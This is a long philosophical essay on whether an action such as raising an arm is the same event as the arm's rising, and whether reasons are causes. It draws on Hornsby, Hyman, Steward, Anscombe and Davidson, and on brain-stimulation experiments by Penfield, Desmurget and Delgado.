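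Hornsby's argument from causation is stronger. To raise an arm is to cause it to rise, so she infers that the raising is an event that causes the rising. The events that cause an arm to rise are inside the body, and therefore the raising is too.

Hornsby identifies this inner event with the agent's trying. Her evidence includes a patient, described by William James in 1890, who had lost all feeling in one arm but could still move it. Someone asked him to close his eyes and put his hand on his head, then held the arm down. When he opened his eyes, he was surprised that his hand wasn't there. He had tried to move his arm, but it had not moved. She thinks that we also try whenever we act intentionally and succeed. If so, the driver's action can be a trying that caused his arm to go up.

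She supports this with a puzzle about a man who learns that he can contract certain muscles by clenching his fist. When an experimenter asks him to contract them, he clenches his fist. If his clenching caused the contraction, it must have come first, but the fist's closing comes after the contraction. So his clenching cannot have been the fist's closing. However, Hornsby later says that she is inclined to deny that anyone contracts his muscles by clenching his fist.

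On this view, the contraction of the driver's muscles was an effect of his action rather than its cause, as people usually suppose. Melden would have welcomed this conclusion, but the trying may have causes of its own, including earlier events in the brain.

The main objection to the view that the action is inside the body is that we can see people raise their arms. If the view were true, we would see only the action's effects. Hornsby suggested that we might see an action by seeing its effects, or by seeing the person while it occurs. Hyman answers that we do not see an engine's pistons move when we see the car accelerate, and we do not see a door open inside a house by looking at the house. These comparisons seem to refute the idea that we see something inside a man by seeing his arm.

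According to Zárdai, in *Agents in Movement*, Hornsby later gave up the view and criticised it. By 1993 she was arguing that we cannot find actions by looking through a series of bodily events. Steward describes Hornsby's example, in which Peter switches on a kettle. Neurons fire, muscles contract, a finger moves, a switch goes on and the element warms up. No further experiment would tell us how much of this was Peter's action, and our ordinary way of talking does not settle it either.

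### Alvarez and Hyman: the action is a causing

Alvarez and Hyman agree with Hornsby that raising an arm is causing it to rise, but they deny that the action is an event that causes the rising. On their view the driver's action is his *causing* of the arm's motion, and the motion is the action's "result". Alvarez defines an action's result as the event that must happen for someone to have performed that action. A death, for example, is the result of a killing. Identifying the action with its result would equate causing an event with the event caused, which she calls a category mistake.

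Some phrases do work in the way she rules out. Hyman remarks that if I take a bath, the taking is the bath, because "take" does not stand for a relation between me and something else. He thinks "cause" does stand for a relation, and that this relation must hold between distinct things. So causing a motion is more like taking a chocolate than taking a bath.

Hyman also argues that the causing is not a further event that causes the motion. When an explosion rocks a building, there are two events, the explosion and the building's motion. Suppose the explosion's rocking of the building were a third event that also caused the motion. Then the third event would rock the building too, its rocking of the building would be a fourth event, and so on without end. Hyman concludes that "a causing is not a cause". When Davidson's queen poisons the king, her killing him is, roughly, the causal relation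 between her and his death, so it is not among the events that led up to the death. Hyman answers Wittgenstein's question by saying that what is left over is the fact that I made my arm go up.

Hyman's regress resembles Davidson's remark about the egg, and each man uses his point to avoid multiplying events. Davidson concludes that making the arm go up adds no event to the arm's going up, so the action can be the arm's going up. Hyman instead concludes that the action is not an event.

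The argument depends on the premise that to raise one's arm is to cause it to rise. It would be odd to say that the driver "caused his arm to go up", because it suggests that he used a machine. Hyman replies with a point from the philosopher Paul Grice, that a misleading remark can be true. It is misleading to say that a man has begun his dinner when he has finished it, but it is true. Similarly, Hyman says, the driver did cause his arm to rise, although we keep the phrase for indirect cases. Alvarez asks what else raising an arm could be, if the arm rises but the man does not make it rise.

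Zárdai doubts that the grammar supports so much. He lists transitive verbs that do not report any causing, as in "They need a bigger house" and "I admire your courage". These examples don't count against Hornsby and Hyman, who are talking only about the class of verbs that includes "boil" and "move". "Need" is not in that class, since "They need a house" does not entail that a house needs. Zárdai's better suggestion is that the transitive "move" may just describe motion more specifically, by applying only to motions that are actions. Then "He raised his arm" and "His arm rose" could describe one event, the first more specifically, as "oak" describes a tree more specifically than "tree" does. The grammar alone cannot rule this out.

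### Steward: causes and causings

Steward also takes actions to be causings, but she still counts them as events. She compares a person with a washing machine. Switches click and circuits close inside the machine, and these events are among the causes of the clothes' spinning. But none of them is the machine's spinning of the clothes, which we can watch through the door without seeing any of the circuits. The whole machine spins the clothes, so its spinning of them does not take place in just one of its parts. Similarly, she thinks the driver's raising of his arm takes place where he is, not somewhere under his skin.

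Steward rejects the view that the causing is a longer event, with the cause and the effect as its parts, because it would imply too many actions. Suppose that Peter gets his teacher's attention by raising his arm. If his raising of the arm had the arm's rising as a part, his alerting of the teacher would have her becoming alert as a part. These would then be two actions, and each further effect would add another. Steward wants to keep Anscombe's and Davidson's view that Peter performed only one action.

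She answers the puzzle of the clenched fist by saying that a causing can go on after the event it causes. A golfer's hitting of the ball continues through the swing, after the club has met the ball. In the same way, the man's contracting of his muscles, which was the same action as his clenching of his fist, went on until the fist was closed. This is plausible for the golfer, but it is less natural to say that a man is still contracting a muscle after it has contracted.

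In her *Reply to Alec Hinshelwood*, Steward adds an argument from Leibniz's law. Someone can raise his arm eagerly to answer a quiz question, but an arm cannot rise eagerly. She concludes that the raising and the rising are distinct, even though we look in the same place to see them, as with a statue and its clay. Davidson has an answer to this like his answer about intentional and unintentional flippings of a switch. "Eagerly" describes the man's attitude to what he was doing, and "rising" doesn't mention him, so the two words sound wrong together whether or not there was only one event.

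Steward also concedes that if I cause my arm to move, it may not follow that I cause an *event* of its moving. Perhaps causing a thing to change is not always causing a change, in the sense of a separate item that is the effect of what I do. She says this idea needs more work, but if it is right, the argument that the action and the motion must be two things loses its main premise.

### One change and two powers

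In "Aristotle on Action" (2007), Ursula Coope defends the view that my arm's going up is my raising it when the movement is the exercise of a certain kind of causal power of mine. She draws on the *Physics*, where Aristotle says that a teacher's teaching and a pupil's learning are one change, as the road from Thebes to Athens is also the road from Athens to Thebes. The change takes place in the pupil, and it is an exercise of both the teacher's power to teach and the pupil's power to learn.

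The Aristotelian view identifies raising an arm with the arm's going up, as Davidson does, but without his causalism. Hyman also defines an action as the exercise of an active power, and he and the Aristotelian disagree only about whether the exercise of my power to raise my arm is the arm's motion or a relation between me and the motion. Hyman's remark that causation relates distinct things does not settle this, since an Aristotelian can agree that I am distinct from the motion and say that my causing it consists in its coming from me.

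On this view, as Alvarez reports it, killing a fly and the fly's dying are also one change. The queen's killing of the king would then be his death, and her pouring of the poison would be its entering his ear, so the pouring and the killing would be two actions. Anyone who identifies every action with its result therefore has to give up the identity thesis. Davidson keeps it because he identifies an action with a motion only where the agent moves his body directly.

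Appealing to Aristotle does not by itself favour either side. In an Oxford thesis, Alanen (2022) observes that philosophers with very different views of action claim him as a forerunner.

Zárdai reports a related objection to Hornsby from Rowland Stout. When the sea washes away a sandcastle, the sandcastle's collapse is part of the process of the sea's washing it away and does not come after it. In the same way, a finger's moving is part of the process of the agent's moving it. Zárdai goes further and says that Sylvia's raising her arm is simply the activation of her ability to raise it. The raising includes the arm's going up and cannot be separated into a part that causes and a part that is caused.

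Douglas Lavin's "Must There Be Basic Action?" (2013) questions the assumption, behind most of these theories, that there are basic actions, which people do not perform by doing something else. Davidson needs such actions because he takes each of them to be just a bodily motion with the right kind of cause. Lavin doubts that there are any. He draws on Anscombe and on Michael Thompson, who argued that raising an arm has stages that are themselves things one does on the way to raising it. If that is right, no stage is a mere motion that becomes an action by having a mental cause. We understand the motion as a stage of the action, rather than the action as a motion with a certain cause.

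The driver may not intend to raise his arm halfway, since he has probably never thought about it. But even if Lavin is right, it does not follow that the raising and the rising are two events. Every oak is a tree, though we do not get an oak by adding something to a tree. Davidson said much the same about adding, and he and Lavin disagree about whether a motion's causes can explain what makes it an action.

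### From the motion to the action

Alvarez uses the difference between a motion and a moving against philosophers who hope to fit reasons into the scientific picture of the world. They say that mental states are, or are realised in, states of the nervous system, that these cause bodily movements, and that the movements are our actions. She replies that they equivocate on "bodily movement". Her own argument runs:

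1. Events in the nerves and brain cause motions of the body.
2. These motions are the results of our actions, and are not themselves our actions.
3. So the fact that neural events cause the motions does not show that they cause our actions.

This argument is valid, and its conclusion is true if the second step is. But Alvarez then says that the neural events "do not cause actions but their results", which does not follow. A spark may cause both a fire and an explosion, even if the fire is not an explosion. To show that neural events do not cause the driver's action, she would need to show that a cause of an action's result is never a cause of the action.

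A cause of an action's result is not always a cause of the action. Suppose a shout of "Draught!" makes a man shut a door. The shout is a cause of both the door's shutting and his shutting it. But if a gust of wind helps the door along as he pushes, the gust is a cause of the door's shutting but not of his shutting it. Whether a cause of the result also causes the action depends on how that cause is related to the person's causing the result.

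Steward's washing machine suggests how to sort the events in the driver's case. Pressing the start button causes the machine to spin the clothes. The motor's turning causes the clothes to spin, but it is how the machine spins them, not what makes the machine spin them. The contraction of the driver's muscles seems to be like the motor's turning. It caused his arm to go up and was how he raised it, but it did not get him to raise it. The events in his eyes and brain by which he noticed the turn are more like pressing the button, since they came before he did anything and led him to raise his arm. There will be events in between that we cannot confidently place in either group, as there were with Peter and his kettle.

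Fred Dretske's theory of behaviour explains this pattern. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) he holds that behaviour is a process in which something inside an animal causes a motion of its body. The motion is the product of the process, not the behaviour itself. He distinguishes a cause of an event from a causing of it because the cause is usually over before the event occurs, while the causing cannot exist until the event does. Steward cites this reason, but she holds that the agent must do the causing, whereas for Dretske an inner event does it.

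On Dretske's account, the contraction of the driver's muscles is part of his behaviour. A part of a process does not normally cause the whole, just as the second act of a play does not cause the play. So "What made the arm go up?" is about the product, while "Why did he raise it?" is about the process, and citing the contraction answers only the first question.

But Dretske thinks that processes have causes too, and he distinguishes two kinds. A triggering cause sets the process off at a particular time. A structuring cause explains why that kind of trigger leads to that kind of motion. When a bell rings and a trained dog salivates, the bell is the triggering cause and the training is the structuring cause. Without the training, the dog might have pricked up its ears or done nothing. For the driver, noticing the turn was a triggering cause of his raising his arm. Learning to drive was a structuring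 cause, because it explains why noticing a turn leads him to raise his arm rather than whistle. Dretske argues that beliefs and desires explain behaviour mainly as structuring causes. This account suits habits better than signals invented on the spot, where it is harder to find anything in the past that linked the thought to the movement.

If the driver's action is his causing of the motion, or a process that has the contraction as a part, Melden was right that the contraction of the muscles caused the arm to go up and did not cause the action. This is consistent with the principle that an event's causes are the same however we describe it, so Melden no longer needs to reject claim 3. But he must give up claim 1 and admit that the driver's action was not the motion that a bystander could describe as the arm's going up.

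He also fails to establish his stronger conclusion, that actions have no causes. Dretske holds that they have two kinds of causes. Hyman describes one man frogmarching another as a case in which one agent causes another to act, so he too allows that an action can have a cause. If noticing the turn, or the neural events involved in noticing it, led the driver to cause his arm to rise, Melden's fear that causes would make the driver a helpless victim applies as before.

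The distinction between causing a change and the change itself also applies to inanimate things. Hyman holds that the sun acts when it melts butter and the wind acts when it bends a branch, and in each case the causing is not the change caused. Physics can still explain why the sun melted the butter, so the distinction alone does not show that the driver's raising of his arm has no causal explanation.

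## Asking for someone's reason and asking what moved the body

Anyone who sees the driver's arm go up can ask him "Why are you doing that?" or ask a doctor what made the arm move. A causalist thinks a full answer to either question would give a cause. Anscombe thought the questions differ in kind, and she spends most of *Intention* trying to explain how.

### Refusing the question "Why?"

Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of "Why?" applies. If she said that this sense asks for the person's reason for acting, she would have to explain what a reason for acting is, and her explanation might be circular. It also can't be just any "Why?" about something a person did, because "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" answers such a question without giving a reason for knocking the cup off. So she starts with the answers people give when they reject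 the question.

Someone can refuse the question "Why are you doing that?" by answering "I didn't know I was doing that". A driver could give this answer if a passenger asked why he was waking the child, but he would accept the question if she asked why he was raising his arm. Someone who answers "It was involuntary" also seems to refuse the question, but Anscombe can't rely on this answer, since the difference between voluntary and involuntary movements is part of what she wants to explain.

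She turns instead to how people know about their own movements. A man usually knows whether his knee is bent without observing it, since he does not go by a tingle or any other sign. He can know about the movements of his gut only as a doctor might. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, adds the case of a woman in physical therapy who sees in a mirror that a machine is moving her arm in circles. If someone asks why she is doing that, she can answer that she isn't doing it and has only observed it.

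People also know about some movements without observation but do not make them intentionally, such as the jerk that sometimes comes as one falls asleep. The sleeper feels the jerk without having to look, but he could find out its cause only from evidence, as a physiologist would, so he too can refuse the question.

Sometimes "Why?" is a request for evidence. A student who says that she is going to fail an exam is making a prediction if she answers that she has failed all the others, but expressing an intention if she answers that she wants to annoy her parents.

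Someone who answers "For no particular reason" or "I was just doodling" is not refusing the question. Anscombe compares these answers to "None" from someone asked how much money he has in his pocket. But "for no particular reason" does not always make sense. In one of her examples, a man hunts out all the green books in his house and spreads them carefully on the roof. If he says he did it for no particular reason, we know what the words mean, but we do not understand him. She also argues that if people could never give any other answer, there would be no such question and no intentional action.

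These tests fill a gap in Melden's account, which did not explain why the driver's signal on Monday was an action and his spasm on Wednesday was not. Asked why he raised his arm, the driver can answer "To signal" on Monday, but on Wednesday he will say that he didn't raise it. Anscombe denies that we mention an extra feature an action has at the time when we call it intentional, so she does not look for anything that Wittgenstein's remainder could be.

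A causalist will ask why the driver can answer on Monday but not on Wednesday, and will suggest that the movements came about differently. Speaks makes the related point that if we ask how someone can know without observation that he is walking to the refrigerator, it seems natural to reply that he is doing it intentionally. If that is right, the knowledge depends on the action's being intentional, so it cannot be what makes the action intentional.

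### Startled into knocking over a cup

Someone who gives a start at a loud noise and knocks over a cup knows that he gave a start without having to observe himself. He also knows what made him do it, without having to compare several noises. Anscombe calls this mental causality. A mental cause is something a person perceives, feels or thinks that produces a reaction in him without being his reason for it. In *Anscombe II*, Holton uses her example of somebody who jumps back when a crocodile leaps and barks.

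If we ask the man why he knocked over the cup, he can answer at once, as he could if he had done it on purpose. But he answers with a cause, as a doctor would in explaining a reflex. His answer therefore has something in common both with giving a reason and with explaining what moved the body. Mental causes can also produce intentional actions. A man may intentionally walk up and down because martial music excites him, but the excitement is not his purpose in walking.

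Anscombe distinguishes mental causes from the objects of feelings. A child sees a piece of red stuff on a staircase and asks his nurse what it is. She says it is a bit of satin, but he hears "a bit of Satan" and is terrified. He is afraid of the red stuff, but the nurse's remark caused his fear.

She also distinguishes mental causes from motives. A man may kill someone because that person killed his brother. The brother's death is in the past, like the noise that made someone jump, but to act in revenge a man must think that somebody has done him harm. He loses his reason for the killing if we persuade him that the dead man never touched his brother, but the noise still made the other man jump even if we persuade him that it was harmless.

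The line between a reason and a cause is not always clear. "I put it down because he told me to" might describe a nearly automatic response to a sharp command, or the decision of someone who thought about who was giving the order and whether to obey. Anscombe thinks we are more inclined to speak of a cause in the first case and a reason in the second, and that there is no definite point where one becomes the other.

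Davidson says the driver's action was caused by his noticing that the turn was coming up. This event looks like what Anscombe calls a mental cause, and she could accept that it led him to raise his arm when he did. But "I noticed my turn" would give his reason only because we can fill in that he wanted to warn the traffic. Someone who threw up his arm in alarm at noticing the turn might say the same words.

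### Objections to the test

Holton doubts whether knowledge without observation is clear enough for so much to depend on it. Many people regard proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, as a kind of perception, and if they are right, a man may after all observe that his knee is bent. Anscombe says we observe something when we go by a sensation we could describe separately. But people can see things at the edge of their vision without being able to describe such a sensation, and they are surely observing those things.

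Speaks has an objection that would remain even if the idea were clear. Someone who falls over because he is dizzy may know without observation that he is falling and why, but he isn't falling intentionally. Anscombe can reply that dizziness is a mental cause and not a reason, since it does not matter whether he thinks anything good or bad about it. That seems right, but then tests of what a person knows cannot pick out intentional actions by themselves. She also needs the ideas of good and harm, and of something the person wants.

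In a well-known counterexample from Davidson, a man presses hard as he writes, hoping to make ten legible carbon copies, but has no idea whether the marks are reaching the tenth sheet. If they are, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it. Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, reports Michael Thompson's answer. The man knows that he *is making* ten copies, and this can be true while he is still failing, because he can press harder and start again if the tenth sheet is blank. Kietzmann admits that the answer works less well for someone who has only one attempt, but thinks such cases are marginal.

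Another response, which Speaks takes from Kieran Setiya, is the weaker claim that anyone who acts intentionally is doing *something* that he believes he is doing. The copier knows at least that he is writing. But Speaks points out that this condition no longer separates what a person does intentionally from what he doesn't. A man who unintentionally alerts a burglar by turning on the light meets it, because he knows that he is turning on the light.

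In *Actions and questions*, O'Brien rejects the comparison between answering "No reason" when asked why one is doing something and answering "None" when asked how much money one has. Someone who asks how much money I have does not assume I have any, so "None" answers the question. But someone who asks why I am raising my hand assumes that I see some point in raising it. "No reason" corrects this assumption, much as "I didn't steal the tarts" corrects someone who asks why I stole them. If O'Brien is right, a person idly drumming his fingers who says "No reason" refuses the question, although he is drumming them intentionally.

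O'Brien considers two ways of saving the test. The first is to say that the question applies whenever it draws out a person's special knowledge of what he is doing, as it does when he answers "No reason." She replies that this knowledge would then be the mark of intentional action, and the question would be unnecessary. The second is to say that the question only has to apply to typical intentional actions. She suggests that acting for a reason is typical because adult humans have complicated plans and obligations and seldom do things for nothing. We also ask people for their reasons for believing or preferring something, and nobody concludes that a belief is by definition anything we can ask about in this way.

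O'Brien's argument is convincing against anyone who treats the question as a condition that every intentional action must meet. Scholars disagree about whether Anscombe meant it so strictly. Either way, an example of someone drumming his fingers for no reason does not show that reasons are causes when people do have them.

### Jones shuts the door

Anscombe went further in "The Causation of Action" (1983), where she distinguishes three enquiries into one action. *G. E. M. Anscombe and the Problem of Consciousness* sets them out through her example, in which someone she calls N says "Shut the door, Jones!" and Jones shuts it.

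A physiologist treats Jones as a complicated mechanism. He traces the sound of the order from the ear to the brain, and then to the muscles of the arm. Anscombe says this enquiry takes us "in and in".

A historian or an inquisitive neighbour will want to know why N gave the order and why Jones was inclined to obey. To find out, he has to learn how Jones and N have dealt with each other and with other people, and what they believed, wanted and decided. This enquiry takes us "back and back", away from Jones's body and into the world he lives in.

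We can also ask what Jones was shutting the door for. He may say he did it because he wanted to keep the heat in, or because he wanted to do as N asked. Here "because" means much the same as "in order to", and Jones is giving an end, something he wanted beyond the shutting itself.

| | Physiological enquiry | Historical enquiry | Enquiry into intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Processes in Jones's body | Dealings between Jones, N and others | What Jones was aiming at |
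| Evidence | Recordings from nerves and muscles | Memories, letters, what people said and did | What Jones says, and whether his other conduct fits it |
| Who can answer | A physiologist; Jones has no special authority | Anyone who knows the story | Jones first, though he may lie or deceive himself |
| Form of answer | "The sound set off impulses that made his muscles contract" | "N told him to, and he was afraid of N" | "To keep the heat in" |
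| Dependence on description | Explains the motions of his body, whatever the words meant | Explains the shutting as a response to an order | Explains only what he did under descriptions he had in mind |

Some of these differences prove little about causation. A pathologist and a detective use different evidence to find out how a man died, but both are looking for causes. Davidson also accepts that explanations depend on description. The differences in who can answer and what form the answer takes matter more. Jones can say what he is shutting the door for without investigating himself, and the end he mentions may never come about. If a window is open, the heat will escape, but "To keep the heat in" will still be the right explanation, whereas a cause must have existed or occurred.

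The causalist replies that Jones's *wanting* to keep the heat in did exist, and that it caused him to shut the door. Anscombe agrees that wants can be causes. A wish to impress somebody may cause a person to make a fool of himself, and anyone who mentions the wish is then reporting what led him to do it. But she thinks that "I wanted to keep the heat in" usually states Jones's aim, not an earlier state that caused him to act. Most causalists accept this as an account of what Jones means, but claim that his statement is true only if the want also had an effect on him.

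Anscombe accepts that the history of N's order is causal too, though in a sense that Hume's followers would not recognise. Jones may have wanted to please N before, in much the same circumstances, and left the door open. He could also have refused this time. So there is no regular sequence of orders and shuttings, and the order did not make the shutting necessary. Davidson would agree but say that some law must cover the two events under other descriptions. Anscombe sees no need for such a law. She thinks there are many kinds of causation, and remarks that Aristotle recognised some of this variety in his four causes, "but four is not enough".

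Some answers still do not fit neatly under just one of these three enquiries. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright noticed that people often act in response to what he called symbolic challenges, such as orders, questions and traffic lights. Kietzmann reports that he thought "The light turned red" gives a driver's reason for stopping, though it mentions a past event and no aim. "N told me to" is the same sort of answer. It belongs to the history of the action, and Jones may also offer it as his reason.

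### A belief about a bank

If we knew enough about Jones's brain, perhaps we could read his beliefs and wishes there, and the physiologist would no longer have to ask about anything else. Anscombe argues against this with a belief that a certain bank is open at five o'clock on Thursdays:

1. Suppose that being in some brain state is enough, by itself, for having this belief.
2. Someone could in principle produce that brain state artificially, in a man whose life had never included banks, clocks or days of the week.
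3. We would then have to conclude that this man believes that the bank is open at five o'clock on Thursdays.
4. That conclusion is absurd, so the brain state is not enough by itself.

Similarly, no examination of what goes on inside a man will reveal whether he is signing a cheque, a petition or a death warrant.

*G. E. M. Anscombe and the Problem of Consciousness* notes that many people would no longer find the conclusion absurd. They might say that the man has the belief but doesn't know how he came by it. This is hard to accept because, if we asked him what a bank was or what he would do on Thursday, he could tell us nothing unless the experimenter had also given him many other beliefs, and the same question would arise about those.

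Anscombe's argument shows that a physiologist who looks only inside Jones cannot say that a belief about a bank got him up, but it does not show that a belief cannot be a cause inside the body. Ann's burn is a sunburn only because of where she fell asleep, yet it is on her shoulder and can keep her awake. Similarly, Jones's brain state may amount to a belief about a bank only because of the world he has lived in, and it may also get him out of his chair on Thursday afternoon.

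### What "because" adds

The case for causalism therefore rests more on Davidson's argument about "because" than on what goes on in the brain. *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* compares two statements about a man who exercised, wanted to lose weight and thought that exercise would do it. One is that he exercised *and* had this desire and belief, and the other is that he exercised *because* he had them. The first can be true when the second is false, for instance if he exercised only because his doctor was watching. Davidson explains the difference causally, holding that "because" adds the claim that the desire and belief caused the man to exercise.

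One of his later examples shows the gap more vividly. A cook wants a tasty stew and believes that sage would improve it. He adds sage, but only because he mistakes it for parsley or because somebody bumps his hand.

Kietzmann observes that Davidson's argument is an inference to the best explanation. Davidson challenges his opponents to suggest something better than a cause to turn "and" into "because", but he does not prove that only a cause could do so. If they can, he loses his main ground for thinking that some event connected with the reason must have caused the action.

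Kietzmann finds one answer in Anscombe's idea of practical knowledge, the knowledge people have, without observation, of what they are doing and why. On this view, the reason for which someone acts is the one that belongs to his practical knowledge. When the driver raises his arm only to signal, he knows himself to be signalling, and his wish to wave to a friend is a reason he has but does not act on.

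The difficulty is that people deceive themselves. Adrian gives money to Betty, who is in financial trouble, and sincerely believes he is doing it to help her. But he is doing it to look generous, so the reason he would give is not the reason he acts. Davidson can say that Adrian's mind is divided, and that the wish to look generous caused the gift while the wish to help only made sense of it.

Von Wright's answer allows for self-deception. He held that a person's reason for acting is the one that best fits the whole story of his life, character and other actions, and that ideally the person and those who interpret him will come to agree about it. Those who know Adrian may notice that he gives only when somebody is watching. If they convince him, von Wright says, he connects his action with his motives in a new way that fits more of the facts about him, rather than discovering a causal connection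 that was there all along.

*On an imaginary dialogue between a causalist and an anti-causalist* applies the same idea to Maria, who could be cycling to work for the environment or to lose weight. If she belongs to the Green party, always recycles and turns off every appliance at night, we have grounds to think she cycles for the environment. If the evidence is still evenly balanced, we can ask whether she would cycle if she were naturally thin. If we cannot answer that either, D'Oro thinks that bringing in causes would be like settling a drawn tennis set with a game of football.

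Alfred Mele, an American philosopher who defends causalism, replies that D'Oro treats real people as if they were characters in a novel. Unlike a character, Maria has real psychological processes, and something about them makes it true that she cycles for one reason and not another. D'Oro does not deny that Maria has these processes, but holds that we do not cite them when we show that an action was the reasonable thing to do.

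D'Oro's test seems to help Mele. Asking whether Maria would still cycle if she were thin is asking whether her wish to lose weight makes a difference to what she does, which is very close to asking whether the wish is a cause. One might use the same kind of test to find out whether damp was making a wall crumble. D'Oro can reply that the test concerns only what Maria would find reasonable to do, but the question was about what she does, and people do not always do what they find reasonable.

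The non-causal replies are stronger on how we find out about reasons. Kietzmann points out that in Davidson's own account of interpretation, we work out what people mean, believe and want by looking for the most coherent overall story, and never check for causes. He quotes Geert Keil's complaint that Davidson picks out the most plausible reason and then "just calls it the cause". This shows that the word "cause" does not help us choose between reasons, but the chosen reason may still be a cause. A doctor may also settle on whichever disease best fits the symptoms, and the disease still produced them.

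### Causes that work in the wrong way

Davidson describes a climber who wants to be rid of the man on his rope, and whose wish unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. The wish causes him to lose his grip, but he doesn't let go for that reason, so "because" must add more than causation when we say that someone acted because of a reason. Philosophers call such cases causal deviance, and there are two main kinds.

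In an example that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at somebody, meaning to kill him, and misses. The shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man wanted this death and caused it, but we would hesitate to say that he killed his victim intentionally. His plan goes wrong after he has acted. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong proposed that an outcome is intentional only if it comes about roughly as the agent foresaw in his reasoning. The gunman expected the bullet to kill his victim, so on this proposal he did not kill him intentionally.

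Davidson leaves open whether this proposal deals with the pigs, but he thinks nothing like it will deal with the climber, because the problem there lies between the climber's mental states and the movement of his hand. If we required the want and belief first to cause him to want to loosen his hold, that further want might unnerve him too, and we would have to ask how it loosened his hold. Davidson settled for the view that someone acts with an intention if suitable attitudes cause his action "in the right way", and he called this account incomplete and unsatisfactory. Other causalists have kept looking for the missing condition. In *The Appropiate Causation of Intentional Basic Actions*, for instance, Pears asks how far we must restrict the route from desire and belief to a simple action of this sort.

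If someone asked the climber why he let go, he might say "I thought of how easy it would be to be rid of him, and it made my hand shake". Anscombe could easily classify that thought as a mental cause, like the noise that made someone knock over a cup. But the climber can give this answer only because it is true, and a causalist will ask what makes it true. Anscombe offers no account of that and did not think one was necessary.

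Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, suggested in 1978 looking at what happens during the movement as well as before it. A person who acts guides what he is doing. A climber who meant to drop his companion would have gripped again if he had changed his mind, or opened his fingers further if the rope had caught. The unnerved climber's hand does not adjust in this way. Guidance seems the most promising place to look for the missing condition, but "guides" sounds like another word for something an agent does, and a causalist would still have to explain it in causal terms.

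### Movements from an electrode

Neurosurgeons have sometimes produced movements, and even wishes to move, by electrically stimulating the brains of awake patients. The patients could say whether they had acted, and the surgeon knew what had set off the movement.

Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon in Montreal, operated on people with epilepsy from the 1930s onwards. When he applied an electrode to the motor cortex, the strip of brain that sends commands to the muscles, the patient's hand moved. Penfield often asked patients about this, and he recalled that they always answered something like "I didn't do that. You did." When he made them utter a sound, they said that he had pulled it out of them. They were refusing Anscombe's question, although the current had moved the hand through the same nerves and muscles as an ordinary movement.

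Michel Desmurget and colleagues separated the wish to move from the movement itself in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (2009). They worked with seven patients who were about to have brain tumours removed under local anaesthetic. The tumour was far from the stimulated region in all but one patient, according to Discover's *Found a part of the brain that makes you want to move*. The team stimulated the premotor cortex, a part of the frontal lobe that helps to prepare movements, in four patients, and the parietal cortex, further back, in the other three.

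The premotor patients moved their mouths or limbs and did not notice. One of them bent his wrist, fingers and elbow, but when the team asked whether he had felt a movement, he said no. These patients could truthfully have given Anscombe's first answer, that they didn't know they were doing it. The parietal patients did not move, but spoke without prompting of a "will" or "desire" to move, or of "wanting to". With a stronger current they believed they had moved, though recordings from their muscles showed no activity.

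Itzhak Fried and colleagues had earlier stimulated a different region, the supplementary motor area in the frontal lobe. According to *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, a weak current gave patients an urge to move a particular part of the body, and a stronger current at the same point made the corresponding muscles contract. *Impaired awareness of motor intention in functional neurological disorder* contrasts this urge, which patients could not control, with the parietal patients' experience of wanting to move.

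Neither experience is a reason in Anscombe's sense. She holds that we can always ask a person who wants something what he wants it for, or what he sees as desirable in it, until he mentions some way in which it would be good to have. A parietal patient who wanted to move his foot had no such answer to give. If he had then moved it, he would have been rather like the man who walks up and down because the music excites him.

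According to National Geographic's *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, such studies challenge the idea that the mind lies outside the physical world, since they show that a conscious intention to move comes from electrical activity in neurons. The studies are certainly a problem for that idea, but not for Anscombe, who denied only that a brain state could amount to a belief about banks in someone with no experience of banks. All of these patients had spent their lives moving their mouths and feet, and nobody has used an electrode to make a person who has never seen a road want to signal a left turn.

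The results also call for some caution. *Movement Intention* describes only three parietal patients. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* reports that magnetic pulses applied to the parietal cortex through the skull produced no sensation of movement. But the pulses lasted half a second, whereas Desmurget's currents lasted four, and the pulses mostly reached a different part of the region. The experimenters were also testing for a sense of movement, not an intention. *Free will debates* raises the deeper objection that nobody tested whether the patients could tell an intention produced by the current from one of their own.

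José Delgado, a Spanish physiologist at Yale, described two patients who reacted very differently to electrical stimulation. One clenched his fist when the current came on, even when he tried not to, and told Delgado that the electricity must be stronger than his will. Delgado stimulated the other patient's internal capsule, a bundle of fibres connecting the cortex with lower parts of the nervous system. This patient turned his head and slowly moved his body to one side, as though looking for something. Delgado repeated the stimulation six times over two days with similar results. Each time, he asked the patient what he was doing and got a sensible reply. The patient said he was looking for his slippers, had heard a noise, was restless, or was looking under the bed.

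This patient accepted the question "Why?" and gave the sort of answer that Anscombe expects of someone acting intentionally. Delgado could not tell whether the current had moved the man's body directly, so that he made up a reason afterwards without realising it. It might instead have made him hallucinate something, such as a noise, which he then turned to look for.

If he hallucinated a noise, he looked round for a reason, and the current was a cause of his doing so. We can then correctly cite the electrode when asked about the physiology and the noise when asked about his intention. If the current moved him directly, he was sincere but wrong, and his case is like Adrian's. Practical knowledge cannot then settle what his reason was, because he seemed to have such knowledge but had no reason.

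The patient's replies may help decide between these possibilities. He turned the same way six times and gave a different explanation nearly every time, so probably none of the explanations was why he turned. Delgado could have tested this by giving him his slippers before switching the current on again. If the patient had been looking for them, he should then have stayed still, or at least stopped once he remembered they were on his feet.

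## Whether a complete physiological explanation leaves reasons anything to explain

If the current directly made Delgado's patient turn, the slippers and the noise had nothing to do with it, even if he sincerely gave them as his reasons. Jones had no electrode in his brain when he shut the door, but impulses in his nerves made his muscles contract. Suppose a physiologist could trace those impulses without a gap and so explain every motion of Jones's arm. Jones says he shut the door because he wanted to do what N asked. If the impulses were enough to move his arm, that desire may explain its motion no better than the slippers explained the patient's turning.

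### The man on the ladder

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm, a former pupil of Wittgenstein, turned this worry into an argument in *The Conceivability of Mechanism* (1968). He imagines a theory of the nervous system that can explain and predict every movement of the human body, except those that outside forces produce. Its laws have the form "Whenever an organism of structure S is in neural state q, it makes movement m", and they never mention desires or purposes. He calls the view that some such theory is true "mechanism". Nobody has such a theory, and Malcolm asks whether anybody could have one.

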